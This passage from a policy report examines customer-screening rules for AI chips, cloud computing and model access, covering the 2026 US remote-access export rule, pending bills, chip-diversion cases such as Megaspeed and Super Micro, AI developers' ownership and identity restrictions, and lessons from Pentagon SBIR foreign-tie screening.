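Chinese customers below the threshold need no license, and neither do commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. Officials will consider license applications case by case. In that respect, renting is easier than buying, because the January policy kept a presumption of refusal for exports to Chinese companies' operations outside China.

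Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal "contestable." Operators have a reasonable defense, since Commerce said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that remote computing was outside its regulations.

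The Malaysian operator's chip supplier would also need an export license. Exporters now need one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Officials can therefore ask about a foreign-owned data center's customers before it gets any chips, which is more practical than tracing users afterwards.

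The largest gap may be for chips inside the United States. The rule applies to chips that leave the country and to changes in their use abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company because it applied to American providers and their foreign customers. Today a provider may have to investigate a customer's owners more thoroughly if the chips are in Johor than if they are in Virginia, though sanctions and the restrictions on military and weapons work apply in both places.

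### The two bills

Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House had passed it by mid-November 2026, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026). The November rule reaches cloud services through the movement and use of chips. The bill would give Commerce firmer legal ground by letting it regulate remote access itself, which could include access to chips in the United States. The bill would not by itself create a KYC duty, because Commerce would still have to write rules specifying which customers need a license and what providers must check.

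The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would require less of providers. They could report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, but would not have to. Voluntary reporting may help a provider that notices something odd and doesn't know whom to tell. It doesn't address a provider that never checks for misuse, and a provider might hesitate to report a customer worth $50 million a year.

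### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks only for customers who use enough computing power to develop frontier models. The government would set a threshold with the industry's help and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones. The government would also build up the staff and expertise to run the system, and would try to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

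The threshold distinguishes this from the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to identify a foreign student renting one small server. Its level also greatly affects how many customers a provider must check. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a customer would need about 32,500 H200s running at 40 percent of full speed, more than 40 times the November rule's limit. Very few organizations rent that many chips at once, and a provider would probably know most of them already. The lower limit covers many more companies that providers know less well, and identifying those companies would add the most information.

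Heim, Egan and colleagues went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that compute providers could keep AI systems secure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. They thought providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. Information that providers largely have already can indicate how much computing power a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while demand from users of a finished model tends to rise and fall during the day.

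These signals can help when ownership checks fail. A provider may be unable to find out who owns the Hong Kong holding company, but it can see that a firm that claims to plan delivery routes is using 1,000 chips around the clock. The provider should then ask what the firm is training. Usage data can't show who will receive the finished model, and a customer that knows what the provider looks for could disguise its work by running it somewhat less efficiently.

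Customers can also get around a threshold by splitting their orders. The November rule adds up computing power across data centers that operate as a linked whole, but a customer might rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators. Each would supply about 11 million units, just under the limit, for a total of about 33 million. Training one model across three separate sites is slow and difficult, so splitting is more useful to customers who only want to run models. Some bank customers similarly avoid reporting limits by making many small deposits, and governments respond by collecting reports from all banks in one place. No US agency does this for computing power. Providers could not easily do it themselves, since they would have to tell competitors who their customers are.

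### Cost, privacy and foreign rivals

The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the 2024 proposal and warned of harm to many kinds of companies, users' privacy worldwide and ultimately national security (i2Coalition 2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposal would be ineffective (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)).

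The cost objection is strong against a rule that covers every foreign customer. Many cloud customers spend a few dollars a month and sign up without speaking to anyone. If a provider has 500,000 foreign customers and a basic ownership check costs $100, checking them all would cost $50 million. If only 200 of them rent large numbers of advanced chips, the provider could spend $10,000 checking each of those, for a total of $2 million. This would also find more hidden owners, because $10,000 pays for someone to read foreign company registers. It would do little against hackers, who often need only a small server. Much of the disagreement over the 2024 proposal comes from its attempt to use one set of checks for both hackers and hidden owners.

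A threshold also reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it. Customers that rent hundreds of advanced chips are rarely individuals, and they already give suppliers a good deal of information about themselves. But their beneficial owners are individuals, and a collection of passports and home addresses would attract thieves. Reports on training runs could also reveal a company's plans to officials or, after a leak, to competitors. Providers could limit these risks by deleting records on schedule and sending the government only cases that meet a defined test.

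The hardest objection to answer is that the 2024 proposal would drive customers to foreign rivals, because it applied only to American providers and their resellers. A German company might choose a European provider to avoid the paperwork, and a company with something to hide would have even more reason to do so. In their comment on the proposal, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but advised Commerce not to require reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

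The November 2026 rule addresses this objection differently, by covering any provider with advanced American chips, whatever its nationality. A Malaysian or French operator has to ask the same questions as an American one. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which may push some governments to look for other suppliers. A Chinese customer can avoid the checks by moving to a provider that uses Chinese chips, so the rule's reach depends on how much better American chips remain.

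Operators have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider addressing the 12 million limit and how the rule counts linked data centers. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they sell to Chinese companies separate from the rest. Separation could make honest compliance simpler, but it could also let an operator run several unconnected sites, each just below the limit, so Commerce would need to define carefully what counts as a link.

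## What have cases of hidden AI customers shown?

Few disputes over who is really buying AI chips, computing power or access to models have ended in a court ruling. Most public information about them comes from press investigations, indictments and statements by the companies involved. In several of these disputes, the seller had checked the customer. Nvidia looked into the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and found no Chinese shareholders, but the US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

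### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported about 136,000 of them, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. No company in Southeast Asia bought more. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

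Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In 2023, 7Road sold the Singapore company to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. That November, her firm sold it to a Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

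These sales mattered legally because exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed belonged to a company based outside China "with no China shareholders."

That probably describes Singapore's company records accurately, but other evidence seems to conflict with it. The records show that Alice Huang was managing director for only eight months, until November 2023. Yet US investigators interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Anyone who relied on the records would have contacted the wrong person. A human resources manager in Singapore told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China, that most clients were Chinese and that Tan was never there. At the address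 of Tan's holding company, the reporters found an accounting firm whose employees didn't know how to reach Tan.

The source of Megaspeed's money is also unclear. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported chips worth about 800 times as much. Its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), but the filings show only $844,555 in cash spent on investments that year. If that figure is right, someone else must have financed nearly all of the growth, perhaps through supplier credit or leases. In its public answer, Nvidia discussed shareholders but not lenders, which the SBIR disclosure form covers.

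Tan may be a real owner who built a business quickly on credit, or a nominee for someone else. Nobody has published evidence that settles this. C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that mapped Chinese universities' investments, studied Megaspeed's ownership and said only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. News reports also give Tan's name variously as Tan Yong Pong, Tan Yong Peng and James Tan, which makes the ownership slightly harder to trace.

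Proof that Tan owns every share might not settle the question either. How the export rules treat a company depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and if the people who make Megaspeed's decisions live in Shanghai, a government lawyer could argue that its headquarters is there.

### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Nvidia also sent employees to check whether the chips were where Megaspeed said they were. In October 2025, Nvidia reported no evidence of diversion and described Megaspeed as "running a small commercial cloud," even though Megaspeed was the region's largest buyer.

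More than half of the imported chips were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, which suggests that at least 68,000 Blackwell chips were imported. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips at the data centers, according to inventory details in a report carried by Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia replied that it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centers.

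A US export official had visited one of the Malaysian sites in September 2024 and found equipment still in boxes. Data centers often wait months for power and cooling, so equipment may be left in boxes for innocent reasons, but it is also easy to move after the inspector leaves. To rule out such a move, an inspector would have to match individual chips to import records and return later to confirm they were still there. Nvidia has not publicly described such a check.

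Nvidia was more cautious with Megaspeed than its statements suggested. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. When reporters asked that autumn, Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not say why. A seller can reasonably drop a customer on suspicion, without evidence of a crime. But a server maker or data center landlord who read Nvidia's answer would not have learned that Megaspeed's most important supplier had decided to stop selling to it.

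Customs data also indicate that Megaspeed received another batch of Blackwell chips in late 2025, months after the listing. The chips may have been from an old order. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through intermediaries. A decision by Nvidia therefore doesn't necessarily stop a distributor's shipment.

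The main intermediary, a California server company called Aivres, supplied most of the advanced chips and had a foreign tie of its own. WireScreen, a firm that compiles corporate records, identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that Commerce put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. Nvidia needs a license to sell to Inspur, but legal experts told The New York Times that it doesn't need one to sell to Aivres, an American company. Nobody had to hide anything for these sales to go through. Commerce's suspended Affiliates Rule would not have changed that, because it covered only foreign companies.

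### Allegations, investigations and a blacklisting

Commerce says its own monitoring flagged Megaspeed in 2024. The press first reported the investigation in October 2025. Days later, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to look into Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership" (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). His letter called the matter "yet another case of diversion," although no authority had found that any chips were diverted.

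The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Later that month, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List and said it would presume that license applications should be refused. In the rule, Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. It did not say that they have diverted anything, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The seven include Tan's holding company and a Malaysian subsidiary. Commerce had to list each of them by name because the Affiliates Rule was suspended.

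Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed is paying for the review and can decide what to publish, though the firm may do careful work. Singapore's police are still investigating possible breaches of local law. Tom's Hardware reports that a data center company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital has removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

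A close relationship between a seller's chief executive and a customer's makes it harder for compliance staff to ask that customer awkward questions.

### Chinese companies that rented openly

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, was an important client of Megaspeed, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Alibaba didn't need a false name because US rules at the time generally allowed a Chinese company to rent restricted chips as long as the chips stayed outside China.

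Megaspeed could legally buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba if it was a Singaporean company, but it needed a license to buy them if it was secretly Chinese. Either way, the same customer would have used the same chips in the same building, so it is hard to see why the difference should matter much for the US government's aim of limiting Chinese companies' computing power.

The Wall Street Journal described a clearer example in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, bought servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres for roughly $100 million. INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai, was the customer for the servers' computing power. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and followed US export rules. The companies involved already knew who the customer was and where it was based, so a better ownership check would not have given them new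 information.

Commerce's remote access rule closed much of this route in November 2026. Under the rule's measure of computing power, 2,300 Blackwell chips total about 80 million units, almost seven times the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls." Commerce would not have needed to extend the controls if they had already covered such rentals, which supports the view of the companies that believed they were acting legally.

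### The Super Micro indictment

The largest American prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged one of the company's co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that many of them went to China. They say servers worth at least $510 million were diverted within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

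Super Micro's compliance staff checked this customer by asking questions and arranging inspections, but the indictment alleges that the defendants helped the customer deceive the staff about what was on its premises. By December 2024, Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had their servers, according to a report cited by Fortune (2025).

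Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The company said the alleged conduct violated its policies. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the contractor. If the allegations are true, the customer's paperwork was only part of the problem, because people who stood to gain from the sales were helping the customer pass inspection. An inspector who reports to someone outside the sales department is harder to mislead in this way. The Pentagon's SBIR reviews have a similar protection because the office that searches for foreign ties does not choose the winners.

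An indictment contains only allegations, but in October 2025 the defendant in a smaller case, the owner of Hao Global near Houston, Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Justice Department said that falsified shipping papers had disguised the goods and their recipients, and that more than $50 million of the money involved came from China. The bank transfers were better evidence of who the customer was than the shipping papers. A chip seller usually sees only the payment from the company that places the order, while a bank or an investigator can trace the money further back.

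The Departments of Commerce and Justice charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026. In their statement, the departments describe this as a strong record of bringing smugglers to justice but do not give the number of convictions.

### A fraud case in Singapore

In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China, according to Fortune. The men allegedly lied to suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to a supplier. An anonymous tip started the investigation. The minister who announced the case would not link it to any Chinese buyer, and nobody had publicly established where the servers finally went.

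This gives sellers a reason to ask customers for a written statement about the end user, even though a dishonest customer will lie. A false statement is evidence of fraud that a local court can use without deciding whether an American export rule applies. A buyer who never had to say anything about the end user would be much harder to prosecute in Singapore.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Companies that sell access to AI models can find it harder to trace their customers than chip sellers do, because a server has a physical location, while anyone with an email account and a payment card may be able to use a model. Anthropic had long barred customers in China and other unsupported regions, but a Chinese company could sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore or elsewhere.

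In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help build competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rule evidently applied to some real customers.

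The wording "more than 50 percent" leaves out a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and an American company, whereas the Treasury's sanctions rule starts at 50 percent. Anthropic could still exclude the joint venture under the broader language about control. It might also need that language to exclude a company owned by an individual in Shanghai, since the percentage test refers to ownership by companies. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it would check ownership, or what it would do if it couldn't establish who owned a customer. Megaspeed would pass the percentage test because it has no Chinese ownership on paper.

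OpenAI has relied more on checking customers' location and identity. In July 2024, it began blocking API access from unsupported countries, including China. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said then that eligible customers in China could still use versions hosted outside the country. In April 2025, OpenAI also began requiring a government-issued ID from someone at any organization that wants access to certain advanced models. This is stronger than checking an email address but weaker than checking ownership, because an employee with a valid ID can work for a company with a hidden owner.

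### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy the abilities of its model, Claude. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. It is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build a competing model.

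Ownership rules are nearly useless here because a person who opens an account under a false identity never names the company they work for, so there is no ownership structure to examine. Individual accounts also might not stand out. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a few months. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many accounts and finds related, coordinated requests.

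Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, information attached to the requests and evidence from other firms. Some of the information matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. This evidence is more specific than a Chinese internet address alone, which could belong to anyone. But Anthropic published a summary rather than the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment, and no court has tested the findings.

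The accusations also differ greatly in scale. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. DeepSeek's share is less than 1 percent of the total, so readers can infer very little about DeepSeek from the headline number. Its exchanges could still be valuable if the questions were well chosen.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. The company said people connected to DeepSeek had tried to get around its access restrictions through intermediaries. Reports of the same behavior from two developers are better evidence than a report from one, although both developers favor tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors.

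### Resold access

Anthropic also said the three companies used commercial services that resell access to Claude without permission. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A reseller can serve many customers, so a developer that identifies who runs an account may still not know who is using it.

The buyers include criminals as well as competitors. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency did not say how many attacks depended on resold access. If a developer had closed their accounts, some of these attackers could presumably have switched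 to an open model, which anyone can download without an identity check.

Reselling model access is similar to renting out chips, but resellers may be harder to find. A compute provider that suspects a customer of reselling can investigate a handful of large accounts, while a model developer may have to search millions of small ones. Strict identity checks on all of those accounts would mostly burden honest users.

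### False owners, small stakes, legal gaps and false identities

The cases involve different kinds of problem, and in some of them the true customer was never hidden.

| Case | Kind of problem | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Possibly false ownership | Under investigation, with no finding of diversion |
| Aivres's purchases from Nvidia | Lawful trade that the rules did not cover | Corporate records link Aivres to Inspur, and neither company commented |
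| Alibaba's and INF Tech's rentals | Lawful use that the rules did not cover | Press reports named both customers, and a stricter rule now applies |
| Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia | False identity of the end user | Indictment |
| Hao Global | False identity of the recipients | Guilty plea |
| Singapore server case | False identity of the end user | Criminal charges |
| Accounts at Anthropic | False identity of the account holders | Anthropic's own findings |

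Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify. If Tan holds the shares for someone in China, it is a case of false ownership. If Tan is the true owner but other people run the company from China, the ownership records are correct but don't show who controls the company. If investigators find neither, Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese clients would be the same kind of case as INF Tech's.

None of the cases clearly involves a true ownership stake that is too small for a rule to cover. Such stakes may not be rare, however, because a Chinese investor who owns 45 percent of a cloud company breaks no rule by doing so. Prosecutors therefore have nothing to charge, and most sellers have no reason to investigate. The Chinese investment in a fund buying SpaceX shares was a stake of this kind.

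## Which lessons from SBIR screening carry over to AI?

SBIR agencies' experience with disclosure and follow-up checks is useful to AI companies. But an agency decides whether to give a small company money, while a cloud company decides whether to keep taking a customer's money and usually knows less about that customer. An AI company that looked only at who owns its customers and investors would also miss most of the ways technology left SBIR companies.

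### The six pathways in the AI industry

Each of the six pathways in the Pentagon's 2021 study has a counterpart in the AI industry. Of the six, only Chinese subsidiaries and Chinese venture capital would appear mainly in ownership and investment records.

| SBIR pathway | At an AI developer | Among compute customers and model users | Where a reviewer might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talent program recruits an employee | An engineer takes a second post in China | An employee uses a customer's account for another employer | Employment records and activity logs |
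| Founders close the company and return to China | Senior researchers leave to start a rival | A startup trains a model on rented chips, then moves abroad with it | Events after the check |
| The company sets up a Chinese subsidiary | The developer opens a research office in China | A Chinese subsidiary uses its parent company's account | Company registers |
| Chinese venture capital buys a stake | A Chinese fund invests, perhaps through an SPV | A Chinese fund backs a startup that rents chips | Investor lists |
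| The company works with or sells to defense organizations | The developer does joint research with a defense university | A customer resells access or trains a model for someone else | Contracts, joint papers and usage data |
| Analysts study public records | Outsiders study the developer's papers | Anyone downloads a published model | Usually nowhere |

A list of shareholders doesn't show venture capital funds that considered investing but didn't. An industry insider told Stoff that some funds had obtained sensitive information from startups while taking part in an investment round, then passed it to competitors, including Chinese ones. This is one unnamed person's account, but the risk could also apply to AI, because a frontier developer trying to raise billions of dollars may brief dozens of investors who never buy a share.

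Employers that watch only for resignations can miss employees recruited by talent programs, because these programs don't always ask people to move. In 2017 a Chinese state-owned investment company, Zhongguancun Development Group, hired eight American scientists for a program whose members could contribute to Chinese research from the United States.

Founders may also leave without creating any link to their old employer. According to Stoff, Chinese diplomatic posts organize startup contests in the United States, where graduate students and technology workers pitch businesses based on their research. Winners get cheap financing, housing and free office space in China. CFIUS has nothing to review because no transaction takes place in the United States.

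AI partnerships are hard to judge because one method can have both civilian and military uses. Stoff describes an American professor who had NIH funding to develop hearing aids with AI that separates speech from other sounds. The professor also held a post at Northwestern Polytechnical University's marine school, which does research on underwater weapons. Stoff concludes that the university wanted this expertise for underwater warfare. That is plausible, since picking out a voice in a crowd is like picking out a submarine in a noisy sea, but the post alone doesn't show what the professor did there.

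Scientific publications can reveal partnerships that ownership records don't. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) identifies nearly 1,800 articles from January 2019 through July 2025 that American institutions wrote with laboratories that China itself designates as defense laboratories. The articles involved 45 such laboratories, and 313 of the articles acknowledged US federal funding, which totaled at least $943.5 million. That is about $3 million per article, so the total probably includes the full value of grants that also funded other work. Some of the research predates the government's research security policy of January 2021.

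An AI developer could cheaply run the same kind of search on its research partners and job applicants. A joint article would give the developer a reason to ask questions, though it wouldn't show how closely the coauthors had worked together. The search would also miss unpublished work, which may be the most valuable work at a frontier developer.

Gaster points out that no SBIR company is responsible for Chinese analyses of the program, and an AI developer likewise can't control who reads its papers.

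### What an agency can do that a cloud company can't

| | SBIR applicant | Frontier AI developer | Compute customer | Model user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is vetted? | The company and its key staff | Mainly foreign investors, plus contractors that need classified information | The customer and, in some cases, its owners | The account holder and sometimes its owners |
| By whom? | The agency that makes the award | CFIUS, the Pentagon and the developer itself | The cloud company or data center operator | The developer or a reseller |
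| How many? | Over 28,000 proposals at five agencies in two years | A few developers, some with hundreds of investors | A few large customers and many small ones | Millions |
| How fast? | Weeks or months | Weeks or months | Minutes for a small account, longer for a large contract | Usually minutes |
| With what access to intelligence? | Some, at certain agencies | Government reviewers have access, but developers usually don't | Usually none | Usually none |
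| What can the reviewer withhold? | The award | Approval of an investment, or a contract | Further computing power | Further use of the model |

An agency loses little when it rejects an applicant. The Pentagon turns down about four in five Phase I applications anyway, and the money goes to another company. A cloud company that rejects a $40 million customer may lose the revenue and leave chips idle. Governments therefore can't assume that cloud companies will be as willing as agencies to reject a doubtful case, especially if the sales department helps decide.

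Agencies can also consult counterintelligence officials, who told GAO that they search both classified and unclassified databases and that some of them advise SBIR offices on whether to fund an applicant. The Department of Energy hired three counterintelligence specialists for this work. A cloud company usually has company registers, public sanctions lists, payment details and whatever it can buy from commercial databases. Even a careful company won't find a hidden owner if the only evidence is classified, such as an intercepted phone call.

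Cloud companies have the advantage of dealing with their customers every day, while an agency may hear from an SBIR company only every few months. But cutting off a customer prevents further training without recovering a model the customer has already downloaded, much as repaying an SBIR award doesn't bring back the technology.

### The arithmetic of rare ties

Most applicants and customers have no disqualifying foreign tie, so even a good check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants have such a tie, and a check catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 40 applicants and wrongly flag about 498, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct.

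A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Applied to the 538 flagged applicants, it would keep 32 of the 40 correct flags and only about 25 of the 498 false ones. However, 18 applicants with a disqualifying tie would then pass. The reviewer could instead reject anyone either check flags, which would miss very few applicants with such ties but create many more false alarms.

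| Hypothetical rule | Ties found | Ties missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 10 | About 498 | 7% |
| Two checks, and both must flag the applicant | 32 | 18 | About 25 | 56% |
| Two checks, and either can flag the applicant | 48 | 2 | About 970 | 5% |

In practice, two checks are rarely independent. If both use the same company register, a nominee shareholder who gets past the first check will also get past the second. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as contracts, bank records or an interview.

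This kind of work is too slow for 10,000 customers, but a cloud company could do it for its largest ones. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 are large and that ties are equally common among large and small customers. One large customer would then have a disqualifying tie, and a first check would flag about 11 large customers, ten of them wrongly. An analyst could spend a week on each. If a large customer uses 1,000 times as much computing power as a small one, the large customer with a tie would use about 20 times as much as the 49 small customers with ties combined. Screening only the large customers would therefore cover most of the computing power used by customers with disqualifying ties.

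According to GAO, Homeland Security's SBIR screening plan includes a risk evaluation of each research topic before the department invites proposals. Officials consider whether the technology would attract foreign actors, so reviewers know which proposals to examine most closely. A cloud company can similarly use the size and type of a computing job to decide which customers to check most closely.

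A deep review of the largest customers would miss distillation campaigns like those that Anthropic described, which were spread over many small accounts.

Tips can be much more accurate than checking everyone. NIH received 697 allegations of foreign interference involving people on its awards from 2017 through 2025, according to GAO's *Research Security* (2026), which covers NIH grants to universities and other institutions. Of these cases, 264 (38 percent) involved disclosure violations, and NIH or the institution acted in 223 of those. But tips cover only what somebody notices and reports. Unless it receives an allegation, NIH generally doesn't verify researchers' disclosures beyond the sources required for its pre-award assessment, so the 264 cases don't show how common violations are.

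### Making concealment costly

An SBIR company that hides a foreign tie may have to repay its award and can face prosecution. A cloud company can close the account of a customer that hides one, but that hardly deters a customer it would have refused for telling the truth.

Suppose that access is worth $10 million to such a customer and that the provider catches half of the liars before they use anything. Lying pays on average unless the penalty exceeds $10 million. If the provider catches only 20 percent, the penalty must exceed $40 million. A provider might write that sum into its contract, but it would have difficulty collecting it from a shell company abroad. Better detection is therefore likely to deter more lies than a larger contractual penalty.

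Honest customers also need some chance of acceptance. The 2026 SBIR law removed that chance for companies with a listed tie. A cloud company could preserve it by conditionally accepting some customers with small foreign stakes, for example with a limit on their computing power. NASA did something similar when it funded a company with an indirect Chinese investor and monitored the company more closely.

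### Rechecks, common standards and appeals

Follow-up checks suit cloud companies better than they suit agencies. GAO reports that the Environmental Protection Agency asks Phase II companies for a new disclosure form after the first year. A cloud customer can change owners, train a model and leave in much less than a year. The provider could instead repeat its check whenever someone new pays the bill, computing use jumps or logins start to come from another country. These triggers don't rely on the customer to report a change.

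Common standards would make it harder for a customer rejected by one cloud company to find a more lenient one. Pentagon offices have rated SBIR applicants with the same background differently, which shows the need for such standards. Stoff and colleagues propose a federal center that would vet all applications for federal research money under one standard. Cloud companies could agree on what documents prove ownership and what to do when a customer can't supply them.

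Sharing decisions about companies is riskier than sharing a standard for making them. A company that one provider wrongly rejects can go to another, but a wrong entry in a database that every provider uses could shut it out of the whole market.

In the hypothetical example, 25 of the 57 applicants flagged by both checks are innocent, so rejected customers need an explanation and a way to respond. A provider could tell a customer that it could not identify a holding company's owner, then allow two weeks for the missing documents. Meanwhile, it could limit the customer to a small amount of computing power, which is less damaging than closing the account.

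To avoid coaching dishonest customers, a provider can explain which ownership documents are missing while keeping its methods for detecting suspicious computing use private.

### A government service that checks names

Cloud companies can already search public lists, such as the Treasury's sanctions list. They could also submit the names of a customer and its owners to a government service, which would check them against information that private companies can't see.

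The Air Force runs a limited version. It hired a company to adapt a commercial database for screening, then offered the tool to other agencies for a fee. The tool checks whether the people named in an application appear to work for the applicant, and it can show later changes in a company's profile. In 2024, seven agencies told GAO that they were exploring it. But the tool uses only unclassified information, and cloud companies mainly lack classified information.

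Stoff has proposed two ways to organize a broader service. In 2022 Stoff recommended an independent nonprofit to investigate foreign partners for universities, companies and the government. Stoff argued that no agency could do this without radical change, partly because the law restricted what intelligence agencies could collect about Americans. By 2026 Stoff and colleagues wanted a new government center instead, although its main job would be to vet research funding. Stoff founded a nonprofit of the kind proposed in 2022 and so has a stake in the subject.

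A nonprofit could share its evidence freely because the evidence would come from public sources. A government center could also use secret information but often couldn't explain its answers. For cloud customers, it would make sense for a nonprofit to map the Chinese defense industry's subsidiaries and for the government center to handle only the few cases that public records can't settle.

The service would have to be selective. Five SBIR agencies together handled about 14,000 proposals a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025. A service for customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips might receive about as many requests or fewer, while one that covered every model user would receive millions.

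The service's answers could also mislead providers. A provider might treat "no match" as approval and stop looking, even though it would mean only that the government had found nothing under that name. A provider might also drop a customer who matched only because they shared a suspect's name. The service should therefore tell providers to investigate further instead of issuing a verdict. An independent official should also be able to review secret evidence on a customer's behalf.

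### The cost to researchers of Chinese descent

The government's earlier effort against technology transfer to China frightened many people it never accused. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. It also charged academics with hiding ties to China, and several of those cases collapsed. Stoff rightly argues that a dropped case doesn't mean nothing worrying happened, but a wrongly charged scientist may still lose years of work.

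Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they report that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

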